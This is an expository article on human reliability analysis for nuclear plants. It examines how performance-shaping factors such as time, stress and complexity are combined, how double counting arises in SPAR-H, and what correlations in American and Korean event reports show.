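# Interdependence and double counting among performance-shaping factors

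## How performance-shaping factors are combined and how double counting arises

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks that matter for safety. Much of its literature concerns nuclear power plants, where engineers calculating the risk of an accident need failure probabilities for the operators as well as for the pumps and valves. Boring (2010), in *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, divides the work into three phases: identifying where people could err, building those errors into a model that also covers hardware failures, and estimating the probability of each error. This human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task.

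Plants rarely have enough recorded failures of a particular task to estimate its HEP directly. Analysts therefore start with a *nominal* HEP, the error probability they assume before accounting for conditions, and adjust it for performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions that change the error probability. Typical PSFs include stress, experience, task complexity, the quality of the written procedures and the layout of the controls. In some methods, PSFs are called "performance-influencing factors" or "error-producing conditions".

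The adjustment is usually a multiplier. A bad condition has a multiplier above one and raises the HEP, a good one has a multiplier below one and lowers it, and a condition with no effect has a multiplier of exactly one. Take an invented case. An alarm sounds in a control room, and the crew has to work out which cooling pump has failed and start the spare. Under ordinary conditions crews get this wrong once in a hundred attempts, so the nominal HEP is 0.01. Tonight the crew has less time than the task normally needs, which multiplies the error probability by 3, and the operators are under heavy stress, which multiplies it by 2. The estimate is then

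$$0.01 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.06$$

or six failures in a hundred.

Most methods multiply the factors, but the details vary. In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), the analyst can weaken a multiplier that applies only in part, so a multiplier of 3 at 30% strength becomes (3 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 = 1.6. SPAR-H, which is widely used in the American nuclear industry, multiplies eight factors. The justification for multiplying is weak. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a review for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) trace the practice to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, whose handbook dates from 1983. They also interviewed eight developers and researchers of human reliability analysis methods, who offered no strong mathematical reason for it. The interviewees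 cited convention and the tendency of multiplication to err on the high side, which is preferred in safety work.

Almost all of the same interviewees believed that the factors depend on one another, even though analysts using their methods apply each multiplier as if the factors were independent. They had left the connections out because they saw no clear way to model them. This is understandable given the number of possible connections. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and Boring mentions methods with upwards of 50 factors, which form more than 1,200. In a doctoral dissertation, Groth (2009) observed interdependency in almost every set of PSFs and found few methods that could account for it.

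The practical worry is double counting, where one influence on performance enters the calculated error probability more than once. Park, Jung and Kim (2019), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, give the example of a complex task that adds to the operators' workload. An analyst who applies one multiplier for complexity and another for workload may count the complexity twice.

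### Five relations under one word

When HRA specialists call PSFs "dependent", "interrelated" or "non-orthogonal", they can mean at least five different things. Park and colleagues deliberately use "inter-relationship" to cover correlation, dependency, overlap and combined effects. The broad term is convenient for a survey but doesn't help anyone fix a calculation, because the remedies differ. Paglioni and Groth (2022), in *Dependency definitions for quantitative human reliability analysis*, blame the field's failure to improve its treatment of dependence largely on confusion about basic concepts.

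*Definitional overlap* occurs when the definitions on the analyst's form let the analyst record a single circumstance under two factors. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, found a clear case in time pressure. SPAR-H has separate factors for available time and stress. The method's original definitions place time pressure under stress, but a later guideline says that available time can also refer to perceived time pressure. An analyst who has read both documents could reasonably mark both factors for one hurried crew, and the HEP would be too high even if both multipliers were accurate. Laumann and Rasmussen also point out that nearly every other factor on the form could count as a source of stress, which on their reading leaves only fear of harm for the stress factor to cover on its own. Removing the overlap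 requires rewriting the definitions.

Two factors *co-vary* when they tend to be present, or at bad levels, in the plant at the same time, even if their definitions are distinct. Night shifts and thin staffing, for example, are separate conditions that may occur together. Researchers usually see only analysts' ratings, however, and overlapping definitions will also make ratings move together. Boring uses the co-occurrence of factors as evidence that they are not orthogonal, and treats their definitions as part of the same problem. Laumann and Rasmussen suggest that overlapping definitions could explain the correlation Boring reported between time and stress. Co-variation could also explain it, and the correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right. In the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), a panel of experts rates tasks on each factor. If the ratings on two factors correlate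 too highly, the expert has to merge them into one scale. This rule removes some double counting, but it would also merge two separate conditions that happen to occur together.

Performance-shaping factors can co-vary for several reasons, one of which is that one factor affects another. Too little time makes operators anxious, for example, and complexity raises workload. Two factors can also co-vary because of a common cause, as when a badly run plant has both poor training and poor procedures, though neither causes the other. The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) is unusual in setting out how factors influence one another. For example, it links working conditions to five other factors, and if four of the five worsen performance, the analyst should adjust the effect of working conditions in the same direction. This rule models influence but does not obviously prevent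 double counting. The analyst has already counted the four bad conditions and now counts a further one because of them, which is correct only if working conditions have an effect of their own.

*Interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Stress might triple the error rate of a new operator but barely change that of a veteran. Interaction does not depend on how often the factors occur together. An experimenter could remove all co-variation between stress and inexperience by assigning each independently at random, and still find a strong interaction. Conversely, two factors that nearly always occur together may each multiply the error rate by the same amount regardless of the other's level.

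*Dependence between actions* is a relation among tasks. Tetter, Gunter and Presley, writing for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, use "dependency" for the effect that success or failure at one human action has on later actions. For example, a crew that has blamed the wrong pump is more likely to get the next step wrong too. HRA has separate formulas for this, but the same conditions often affect both steps, and authors have increasingly treated dependence between actions together with interdependence among PSFs. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, consider a plant that has lost all its power, where operators must carry out several actions in order as stress and workload increase. *A Dynamic Approach to Modeling Dependence Between Human Failure Events* (2015) also covers the effects that PSFs have on other PSFs.

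One response has been to model dependency causally. *Improving the Foundational Knowledge of Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis*, a dissertation that Groth supervised, defines dependency as the way task performances and influencing factors are causally connected. Paglioni and Groth (2024), in *Dependency Idioms for Quantitative Human Reliability Analysis*, offer basic causal structures that analysts can combine into larger models. The causal approach helps analysts distinguish causal influence from mere co-variation, but it is poorly suited to definitional overlap. When an analyst records one crew's hurry under two headings, both headings describe the same condition, so there is no causal relation between them to model.

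### When co-variation does harm

Multiplying the effects of time pressure and stress can be correct even if the two usually occur together. Suppose that 3 and 2 are the true multipliers in the control-room case, so that short time triples the error probability whether or not the crew is stressed, and stress doubles it whether or not time is short. A stressed crew that is short of time then fails with probability 0.06, however often the two conditions coincide.

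The harm occurs earlier, when someone estimates the multipliers. Suppose a record covers 10,000 attempts at the pump task. Each condition is present in half of the attempts, but the two tend to occur together. Each is present in 80% of the attempts where the other is present and 20% of those where the other is absent.

| Conditions | Attempts | True HEP | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,000 | 0.01 | 40 |
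| Short time only | 1,000 | 0.03 | 30 |
| Stress only | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Both | 4,000 | 0.06 | 240 |

A researcher who wants a multiplier for short time might compare all the attempts with short time to all those without. The 5,000 hurried attempts contain 270 errors (5.4%) and the 5,000 unhurried ones contain 60 (1.2%), a ratio of 4.5. A colleague does the same for stress and finds 260 errors against 70, a ratio of about 3.7. Both have done their sums correctly. But an analyst who takes the two numbers from the literature and multiplies them gets

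$$0.01 \times 4.5 \times 3.7 \approx 0.167$$

where the truth is 0.06. The estimate is nearly three times too high, although nobody has misread a definition and the multiplication rule is exactly right for this crew.

What went wrong is that most of the hurried crews were also stressed, so the comparison credited short time with part of the work that stress was doing. Write $m_T$ and $m_S$ for the true multipliers of short time and stress, $p_1$ for the share of hurried attempts that are also stressed, and $p_0$ for the share of unhurried attempts that are stressed. The one-at-a-time ratio for short time is

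$$m_T \times \frac{1 + p_1(m_S - 1)}{1 + p_0(m_S - 1)} = 3 \times \frac{1.8}{1.2} = 4.5$$

The fraction is the part of the simple comparison that is due to stress. It equals one when stress is equally common in both groups ($p_1 = p_0$), and the simple comparison is then correct.

Park and colleagues warn that the error can also be an underestimate. Swapping the 80% and the 20%, so that the two conditions tend not to occur together, lowers the one-at-a-time ratios to 2.0 and about 1.1. Their product gives an HEP of about 0.022, roughly a third of the true value. A plant that gives its most complex tasks to its most experienced crews could produce data like this, making complexity and inexperience each appear less harmful than they are.

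Holding the other factor fixed removes this bias. Among stressed crews the error rate is 6% with short time and 2% without; among calm crews it is 3% and 1%. In both groups, the error rate is three times as high with short time. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for epidemiologists, describes this as conditioning on a variable. The bias is called confounding, or omitted-variable bias in some disciplines, and it arises when an uncontrolled common cause affects both the condition under study and the outcome.

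If short time causes stress, then stress is a *mediator*, a step on the path from short time to error. The ratio of 4.5 then measures the total effect of short time, including its effect through stress, while the ratio of 3 measures its effect with stress held fixed. An analyst who knows only that time is short can safely use the total effect if the baseline matches. Crews with ample time fail 1.2% of the time, and 0.012 × 4.5 gives the correct 5.4%. The analyst double counts by also applying a multiplier for stress. If stress does not itself shorten the time available, the ratio of 3.7 for stress cannot be justified as a total effect, and everything in it beyond 2 is confounding.

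For the same reason, a randomised experiment is not an automatic safeguard. A researcher who hurried half the crews at random and let their stress rise naturally could correctly measure 4.5. To measure 3 and 2 separately, the researcher must control both conditions and observe all four combinations. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) describes the medical version of this design, in which doctors assign patients to one treatment, the other, both or neither.

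HRA multipliers are seldom derived this way. According to Baweja and colleagues, the developers of SPAR-H based theirs on a literature review, and SLIM relies on expert panels. The studies in the literature may not have held other conditions fixed. An expert estimating how much worse crews perform when time is short may well picture the usual hurried crew, which is also stressed. Analysts cannot simply reduce the multipliers later to correct the bias, because its size depends on how the conditions coincided in the original data or in the expert's memory, and that cannot be recovered from the published multiplier.

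Co-variation also affects averages. An analyst who assumes the two conditions coincide only by chance will calculate an error rate of 3.0% over all 10,000 attempts, even with the correct multipliers, while the table gives 3.3%. The gap is small here, but it widens as the multipliers grow.

### Interaction depends on the scale

Two factors interact when the effect of one changes with the level of the other, but this definition is incomplete without a way to measure an effect. Suppose crews make errors on 5% of attempts under good conditions and on 10% under either of two bad conditions alone. The error rate to expect under both bad conditions together, if they do not interact, depends on how effects are measured.

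| What stays constant | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 5 + 5 + 5 | 15% |
| Factor multiplying the probability | 5 × 2 × 2 | 20% |
| Factor multiplying the odds | 1/19 × 19/9 × 19/9 = 19/81 | 19% |

The odds of an error are its probability divided by the probability of no error, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each bad condition multiplies the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which gives joint odds of 19 to 81, or a probability of 19%. Walter and Belo give the general formula for each scale, and all three rows are legitimate definitions of "no interaction". Suppose the crews made errors on 17% of attempts. One researcher could correctly report that the conditions strengthened each other's effects, because 17% is above the additive prediction of 15%, while another could correctly report from the same data that they weakened each other's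 effects, because 17% is below the multiplicative prediction of 20%.

Nor can an analyst hope for a pair of harmful factors that is free of interaction on every scale. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) contains a proof that two risk factors with multiplicative effects always have more-than-additive ones, and that additive effects are always less than multiplicative. The algebra is short. With nominal probability $p$ and multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$, the multiplied prediction exceeds the added one by

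$$p(m_1 - 1)(m_2 - 1)$$

which is positive whenever both multipliers are above one. In the example it comes to 0.05 × 1 × 1, the five points between 15% and 20%. Igelström and colleagues state the general lesson: if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the two scales, additive or multiplicative.

The HRA literature tends to use "independent" without naming a scale. Baweja and colleagues conclude that an additive form is appropriate if PSFs are independent and that a multiplicative form may be appropriate if they are not. Yet multiplying fixed multipliers assumes no interaction on the logarithm of the probability, and the same review describes methods that multiply as treating their factors independently. One of the eight interviewees defended independence, arguing that there is little evidence of factors combining to produce more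 than the sum of their separate effects. That argument is about interaction on the probability scale. If it holds, it counts against multiplying, since multiplying two harmful multipliers always produces more than the sum of their separate effects. The other seven thought the factors were interrelated, but they may have meant co-variation or causal influence, in which case the interviewees disagreed less than the tally suggests.

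On the probability scale, SLIM is as multiplicative as the other methods Baweja and colleagues reviewed. They list it as the exception because its analysts add weighted ratings instead of multiplying. But they also report that the analyst then sets the logarithm of the HEP equal to a constant times that sum, plus another constant, and adding to the logarithm of the HEP multiplies the HEP itself.

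The effect of the choice of scale depends on how common errors are. In the control-room case, with a nominal HEP of 0.01, multiplying probabilities gives 6.0% and multiplying odds gives 5.9%, a difference too small for any plant to detect, though adding gives only 4%. The results differ widely for a hard task. If crews fail 30% of the time under good conditions and 60% under either of two bad conditions alone, the predicted failure rate under both is 90% by adding, 84% by multiplying the odds, and 120% by multiplying the probabilities. Because a failure rate above 100% is impossible, SPAR-H includes a correction that keeps the result below one.

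## SPAR-H: multiplying eight factors and capping the result

SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method, fits on a few worksheets, so it is easy to see where double counting enters the result. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Gertman, Blackman and colleagues described it in a 2005 manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*.

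The analyst first decides whether a task is diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do about it) or action (carrying out the response). In the control-room case, identifying the failed pump is diagnosis, with a nominal HEP of 0.01, and starting the spare is action, with a nominal HEP of 0.001. When a task involves both, the analyst calculates the two HEPs separately and adds them. According to Baweja and colleagues, the developers calibrated these nominal rates against two older methods, one of which was the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

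An analyst using THERP looks up a particular slip, such as misreading a gauge, in a long series of tables. SPAR-H has only two starting error probabilities, so the PSFs have to account for almost everything that makes one task riskier than another. The eight PSFs are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes the design of controls and displays), fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst picks a level for each, and each level has a fixed multiplier. Boring and Blackman describe the typical levels as nominal, degraded and severely degraded, with an enhanced level for some factors. They trace the multipliers to THERP where it had suitable values and otherwise to expert judgement.

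Suppose the crew has barely adequate time to diagnose the pump failure (a multiplier of 10), is under extreme stress (5) and faces a highly complex problem (5). The other five factors are nominal and have multipliers of one. The product of the multipliers is 250, and the HEP is

$$0.01 \times 10 \times 5 \times 5 = 2.5$$

which is impossible. None of these ratings is far-fetched for a serious accident. Any product above 100 takes a diagnosis task past certainty.

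### What the correction does

For such cases the worksheet has a second formula. With $p$ for the nominal HEP and $F$ for the product of all eight multipliers,

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{pF}{p(F-1)+1} = \frac{2.5}{0.01 \times 249 + 1} = \frac{2.5}{3.49} \approx 0.72$$

One of the SPAR-H interviews that Baweja and colleagues summarise attributes this correction to statisticians. The manual does not explain it as a theory of how conditions combine, but the formula implies one. Subtracting the corrected HEP from one gives the probability of success:

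$$1 - \text{HEP} = \frac{p(F-1)+1-pF}{p(F-1)+1} = \frac{1-p}{p(F-1)+1}$$

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the denominators and leaves the odds of an error:

$$\frac{\text{HEP}}{1-\text{HEP}} = F \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The correction therefore multiplies the odds of an error by $F$, instead of multiplying the probability as the ordinary rule does. In the example, the nominal odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 250 gives 250 to 99, which is a probability of 250/349, or 0.72 again. However large the odds become, the corresponding probability stays below one.

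The SPAR-H formula is better than capping the HEP at 1, which the guidance for CREAM recommends. Capping would give two diagnosis tasks the same HEP of 1 even if the factors multiplied to 250 for one and 1,000 for the other. The SPAR-H formula gives 0.72 and 0.91, so the analyst can still tell which is worse.

It also changes what the multipliers mean. A multiplier of 10 chosen to describe a tenfold rise in the probability of error now describes a tenfold rise in the odds. The two are nearly the same at low error rates, as the control-room case showed, but they diverge as error approaches certainty. A researcher checking the multipliers against data would need to know which scale the method was using, and in SPAR-H that depends on how many boxes the analyst has ticked.

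The worksheet requires the correction when three or more PSFs are negative, meaning that their multipliers are above 1, regardless of the size of the result. (Baweja and colleagues describe the correction as optional.) But two negative factors can be enough to push the uncorrected HEP above 1. Missing procedures and missing or misleading instruments each have a multiplier of 50 for diagnosis, so together they give a "probability" of 25, with no correction required. If the crew is also under high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, the correction applies and the calculated HEP drops to 0.98. An analyst would obviously record the first result as 1, but even then, adding a bad condition should not make the crew look more reliable.

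None of this deals with double counting. An action task shows why more clearly than a diagnosis task because its HEP stays well below one. The same three conditions have the same multipliers for action, so the ordinary product is 0.001 × 250 = 0.25, and the correction lowers it to 0.20. Suppose the crew was stressed only because it was short of time, and the multiplier of 10 for short time already includes the effect of that stress. The analyst should then leave out the stress multiplier, which gives an HEP of 0.001 × 10 × 5 = 0.05. The worksheet's answer is four times too high even after the correction.

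No formula of this kind could detect double counting, because its only inputs are the nominal HEP and the product of the multipliers. A product of 250 is the same whether it comes from three separate influences or from one influence and its consequences. When the uncorrected HEP is near or above 1, the correction can also hide the problem. Counting an influence twice might produce an HEP of 2.5, which any reader would question, but the correction turns it into 0.72, which looks like an ordinary estimate for very poor conditions.

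### A table of influences outside the formula

The developers knew that the factors affect one another, and the manual contains a table that grades how strongly each of the eight PSFs influences each of the others. In the table, available time has a strong effect on stress, and stress has a strong effect on complexity. Stress can affect complexity because the manual defines complexity as how difficult a task is to perform in its context, and a diagnosis that a calm crew could manage can be very hard for a frightened one.

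The table lists time's effect on stress separately from stress's effect on time, and some influences run only one way. It is therefore more informative than a table of correlations, which would have a single figure for each pair. Eight factors make 56 directed pairs.

Together, the two strong entries form a chain from short time to stress to complexity, the three bad conditions in the example. If the shortage of time caused all the stress and added complexity, and the multiplier of 10 already included every effect of short time, the HEP for the action task would be 0.01. If the three multipliers measure separate effects, each with the other conditions held fixed, the worksheet's 0.20 is about right. These readings differ by a factor of twenty. The manual gives analysts no way to choose between them, because it does not specify whether a multiplier covers a factor's total effect or only its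 separate effect.

SPAR-H analyses always evaluate time, stress and complexity, but evaluate the other five factors only when they seem relevant. Interviewers working with Baweja and colleagues asked why, and were told that someone had decided this after the initial development, apparently because of the plant risk models in which the NRC uses the method. Neither the developer nor the researcher they interviewed about SPAR-H agreed with the decision. The practice directs attention to a group of factors that the manual links by strong influences. Whether the ratings of these factors also move together in real event reports is a separate empirical question.

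The manual's advice is to keep the relationships in mind when choosing levels, so as not to count the same influence twice. For a careful analyst this is worth having. The difficulty is what to do next, because the worksheet has no box for "stressed, but only because time is short". The analyst can change the answer only by changing a rating. Here are the available choices for stress, with barely adequate time and high complexity unchanged:

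| Stress rating | Product of multipliers | HEP for diagnosis | HEP for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (× 5) | 250 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| High (× 2) | 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Nominal (× 1) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Three analysts could agree on every fact about the crew, all take the warning seriously, and still report action HEPs that differ by a factor of four. In the diagnosis column, the last two rows match by coincidence. With stress at nominal, only two negative factors remain, so the worksheet goes back to ordinary multiplication, and the change of formula cancels the change in the rating.

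Lowering the rating also makes the form inaccurate, because a crew that was under extreme stress is recorded as calm. A later reader can't tell whether the operators were calm or the analyst was avoiding a double count, and anyone who uses the completed forms as data on stress will be misled. The formula still multiplies whatever ratings the analyst enters, so the analyst accounts for interdependence by judgment, and the calculation keeps no record of it. Later step-by-step guidance for the NRC's risk analysts explains each stage of producing an HEP in more detail, but it supplements the 2005 worksheets and does not replace them.

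CREAM at least has a fixed rule for adjusting one condition based on others. The rule may itself cause double counting, but two analysts who follow it will make the same adjustment.

### Why the developers assumed independence

The SPAR-H manual, as quoted by Baweja and colleagues, acknowledges that practitioners have historically treated the factors as independent and that the real dependence among so many factors is unknown. In the interviews on SPAR-H, criticism of the method for assuming independence is accepted as valid. The developers had tried to choose factors that were as independent as possible, but factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a smaller set of underlying dimensions, might separate them better.

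Not knowing the size of a dependence is a poor reason to set it to zero, especially when the manual grades some of the influences as strong. But the alternative in 2005 was not obviously better. Analysts cannot tell from a grade of "strong" how far to reduce a multiplier, and guessing 56 numbers would have made the worksheet longer without making it more accurate. The developers of Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment, a British method for nuclear plants, did look for such numbers. One of them told the interviewers that they had examined limited data and held sessions with experts, and that neither had produced robust results about the interrelationships.

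A more doubtful argument from the SPAR-H interviews is that multiplying factors accounts well for those that counterbalance or interact. Multiplying does allow counterbalancing, since a multiplier of 0.1 for extra time cancels a multiplier of 10 for an inexperienced crew. But it does not allow the effect of inexperience to depend on how much time there is. Inexperience multiplies the HEP by 10 in every case, so the two factors do not interact on the logarithmic scale.

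That leaves the convention inherited from THERP, but THERP did not treat all its factors as independent. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which sets out the method, covers stress and experience in a single table. A novice is someone with less than six months' experience of the task. A "dynamic" task, such as keeping track of several plant functions at once, requires more decision-making than following steps in order.

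| Stress | Kind of task | Skilled operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Any | × 2 | × 2 |
| Optimum | Step-by-step | × 1 | × 1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high | Step-by-step | × 2 | × 4 |
| Moderately high | Dynamic | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | Step-by-step | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | Dynamic or diagnosis | HEP of 0.25 | HEP of 0.50 |

On a step-by-step task, inexperience makes no difference at the optimum level of stress but doubles the HEP when stress is moderately or extremely high. This is an interaction even on the logarithmic scale, so no pair of separate multipliers could reproduce it. The effect of stress also depends on the kind of task. For a skilled operator, going from optimum to moderately high stress doubles the HEP of a step-by-step task but multiplies that of a dynamic task by five. The joint treatment is only partial, because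 on dynamic tasks inexperience doubles the multiplier at both the optimum and the moderately high level. In the last row, Swain and Guttmann give the error probability itself instead of a multiplier, so no multiplication can take it above one.

SPAR-H takes its multipliers for high and extreme stress, 2 and 5, from THERP's values for a skilled operator on a step-by-step task. It applies them regardless of the operator's experience or the task. Multiplying the separate factors sometimes gives the same result as THERP. For example, a crew of ordinary experience making a highly complex diagnosis under extreme stress has a SPAR-H HEP of 0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25, the same as THERP's figure for a skilled operator. If the crew is inexperienced, THERP doubles this to 0.50. SPAR-H multiplies it by 10, the value for low experience in diagnosis, which gives 2.5 before the correction and 0.72 after it.

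The comparison weakens the appeal to history, because THERP had a workable way of handling at least one pair of factors jointly and SPAR-H replaced it with two separate lists. It does not show that 0.50 is right and 0.72 wrong, since THERP's numbers rest heavily on judgement. A joint table for all eight factors would have been impractical. With only three levels per factor, it would need 6,561 cells, although a table for just time, stress and complexity would need 27.

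## Stress, time and complexity in American and Korean event reports

If lack of time causes stress, and stress makes a task more complex, the ratings for time, stress and complexity should rise and fall together when analysts apply SPAR-H to real events. Boring examined SPAR-H analyses of 82 incident reports that American nuclear plants submitted to the NRC. The analyses covered 651 subtasks, with separate ratings for diagnosis and action. For each pair of factors, Boring calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two ratings put the subtasks in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

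Available time and stress correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action, the highest figures in each table. Stress and complexity correlated more weakly, at 0.15 for diagnosis and 0.35 for action, although the SPAR-H manual grades both influences as strong. Time and complexity correlated at 0.38 for action but had almost no correlation for diagnosis (−0.02).

The −0.02 correlation between time and complexity is odd, since a confusing fault ought to take longer to diagnose. The instructions to analysts may explain it. When a task takes longer because it is complex, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells the analyst to decide whether time or complexity is the main problem and mark only that one. Ratings made this way would correlate less than the conditions themselves do. The guidance also counts time pressure, both actual and perceived, under the stress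 factor, which could raise the correlation between time and stress. Most of its advice on the factors comes from a 2006 report that Boring also cites for the correlations, so the analysts who rated the 82 incidents may have followed similar rules.

The plants reported on themselves and did not have to describe human performance in any detail, so Boring offers the correlations as an example and not a definitive account. With 651 subtasks, even a correlation of 0.08 is statistically significant, so Boring disregards anything below 0.20. This cut-off doesn't correct for dependence among the subtasks. There are about eight per report, and those from one incident share a plant and probably much of the same situation. A single frantic incident could therefore supply several subtasks with little time and high stress. The effective sample size is probably closer to 82 than to 651.

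Boring suggests two groups of factors based on the correlations. One contains time, stress, complexity, experience and fitness for duty, and the other contains procedures, ergonomics and work processes. The groups fit the action ratings fairly well. In the diagnosis ratings, however, available time correlates only with stress, and the second-highest correlation, 0.55, is between experience and work processes, which are in different groups.

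### The Korean events

Park and colleagues had better data. When a Korean plant has an unplanned reactor shutdown or an unplanned start of its safety systems, the regulator investigates in depth by reviewing logs and interviewing operators. The researchers reviewed 222 such events from 2002 to 2017 and found operator errors in 64. They coded each of the eight SPAR-H factors as 1 if the report mentioned it as contributing to the error and 0 if not.

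| Factor | Error events to which it contributed (of 64) |
|---|---|
| Procedures | 47 |
| Experience and training | 40 |
| Work processes | 32 |
| Ergonomics | 23 |
| Complexity | 12 |
| Stress | 11 |
| Available time | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | 4 |

In this scheme, a factor scores 1 only if the investigators blamed it for the error. If a crew was short of time but the investigators attributed its error to a bad procedure, time scores 0.

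The strongest correlation was again between stress and available time, at 0.651. Procedures and experience came next at 0.646. Complexity correlated with stress at 0.588 and with time at 0.524. Park and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which produced two groups that together accounted for about 65% of the variance. They interpreted the first group (ergonomics, procedures, work processes, complexity and experience) as features of plant design, and the second (time, stress, complexity and fitness for duty) as sources of mental workload. Complexity belongs to both groups. They point out that the workload group resembles one of Boring's, and that Groth's factor analysis also groups complexity with the loads on the operator.

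### Adding 158 events without errors

Park and colleagues used the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For $N$ events, of which $a$ involve one factor, $b$ involve the other and $j$ involve both,

$$\phi = \frac{Nj - ab}{\sqrt{a(N-a)\,b(N-b)}}$$

The numerator is zero when the two factors coincide exactly as often as they would by chance.

The paper gives $a$, $b$ and $\phi$ for each pair but not $j$, so this text solves the formula for $j$ using only the figures that Park and colleagues published. If $N$ is the 64 error events, the coefficient of 0.651 for stress and time would require the factors to coincide in 7.4 events, which is impossible. If $N$ is all 222 events, the answer is 7, and the other 27 pairs also give whole numbers. The significance markers are also consistent with 222 events. The paper marks a coefficient of 0.137 as significant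 at the 5% level, which is correct for 222 events, but with 64 the coefficient would have to reach about 0.25.

The published coefficients must therefore include the 158 events in which no operator made an error, each scored 0 on all eight factors. Once $j$ is known, it is easy to leave those events out. For stress and time,

$$\phi_{222} = \frac{222 \times 7 - 10 \times 11}{\sqrt{10 \times 212 \times 11 \times 211}} = \frac{1444}{2218} = 0.651$$

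$$\phi_{64} = \frac{64 \times 7 - 10 \times 11}{\sqrt{10 \times 54 \times 11 \times 53}} = \frac{338}{561} = 0.602$$

The same steps give very different results for some other pairs.

| Pair | Events with both | All 222 events | 64 error events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and stress | 7 | 0.651 | 0.602 |
| Stress and complexity | 7 | 0.588 | 0.524 |
| Time and complexity | 6 | 0.524 | 0.455 |
| Procedures and experience | 31 | 0.646 | 0.119 |
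| Work processes and experience | 20 | 0.475 | 0.000 |

Investigators blamed procedures in 47 error events, and in 31 of those (66%) they also blamed experience. In the other 17 error events, they blamed experience 9 times (53%). Among the error events, then, whether procedures were blamed is only a weak guide to whether experience was. Adding the 158 events without errors turns 9 out of 17 into 9 out of 175 (5%), and the gap between 66% and 5% produces a large coefficient. Most of that coefficient arises because a factor can contribute to human error only in events that contain one.

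The association between stress and time remains because both are uncommon even among the error events. Time was a factor in 7 of the 11 events with stress (64%) and in 3 of the 53 without it (6%). Including the extra zeros only lowers the 6% to about 1%.

The zeros are correct under the coding rule, since no factor can contribute to an error that did not happen, but they don't show that conditions were good. Some of those 158 crews may have coped with poor procedures, which the coding would not record.

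The factor groups also change. Among the 64 error events, the design group largely disappears: the six correlations between ergonomics, procedures, work processes and experience range from −0.14 to 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.65 for the published ones. The workload group remains, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.60, although those for fitness for duty are based on four events.

Leaving out the zeros also removes an apparent difference between the two countries.

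| Pair | American diagnosis | American action | Korean, as published | Korean error events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and stress | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stress and complexity | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Time and complexity | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Procedures and experience | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

The American and Korean coefficients are not strictly comparable, because Boring's come from graded ratings of subtasks and Park and colleagues' come from yes-or-no codes for whole events. Still, time and stress are the only pair with a strong link in every column.

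The Korean side of that finding depends on seven events. If the two factors had coincided in six, with the totals unchanged, the coefficient among error events would be 0.49. An earlier analysis of the same Korean database illustrates how unstable such numbers can be. Khumalo and Kim (2014), in *Correlation Relationship of Performance Shaping Factors (PSFs) for Human Reliability Analysis*, used a different list of ten factors and reported a correlation of −0.083 between stress and adequate time, and −0.067 between stress and complexity. The smallest set of counts that reproduces their figures is 32 events, with stress in two of them, complexity in two and time in three. In those counts, neither stress event involved time; if one had, the correlation between stress and time would have been 0.36.

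### What a collection of errors can show

Leaving out the error-free events creates a new difficulty, since an event then enters the data only if somebody made an error. In the control-room example, 10,000 attempts at the pump task produced 330 expected errors: 240 with both short time and stress, 30 with short time only, 20 with stress only and 40 with neither. The odds ratio is a convenient measure of the association between the two conditions. It is the product of the "both" and "neither" counts divided by the product of the other two, and it equals 1 when the conditions are unrelated.

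$$\text{Errors: } \frac{240 \times 40}{30 \times 20} = 16 \qquad \text{Attempts: } \frac{4{,}000 \times 4{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000} = 16$$

The two agree because the effects of short time and stress multiply in this example, so the multipliers cancel. In general, with $h$ for the error probability in each of the four situations,

$$\text{OR}_{\text{errors}} = \text{OR}_{\text{attempts}} \times \frac{h_{\text{both}} \times h_{\text{neither}}}{h_{\text{time}} \times h_{\text{stress}}}$$

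The last fraction measures interaction on the logarithmic scale. Suppose short time and stress coincide only by chance, with 2,500 attempts in each situation, but crews facing both fail 18% of the time instead of 6%. The expected errors are then 450, 75, 50 and 25, and their odds ratio is 3. Someone who saw only the errors would wrongly conclude that the two conditions tend to occur together, when the ratio reflects only their combined effect on failure.

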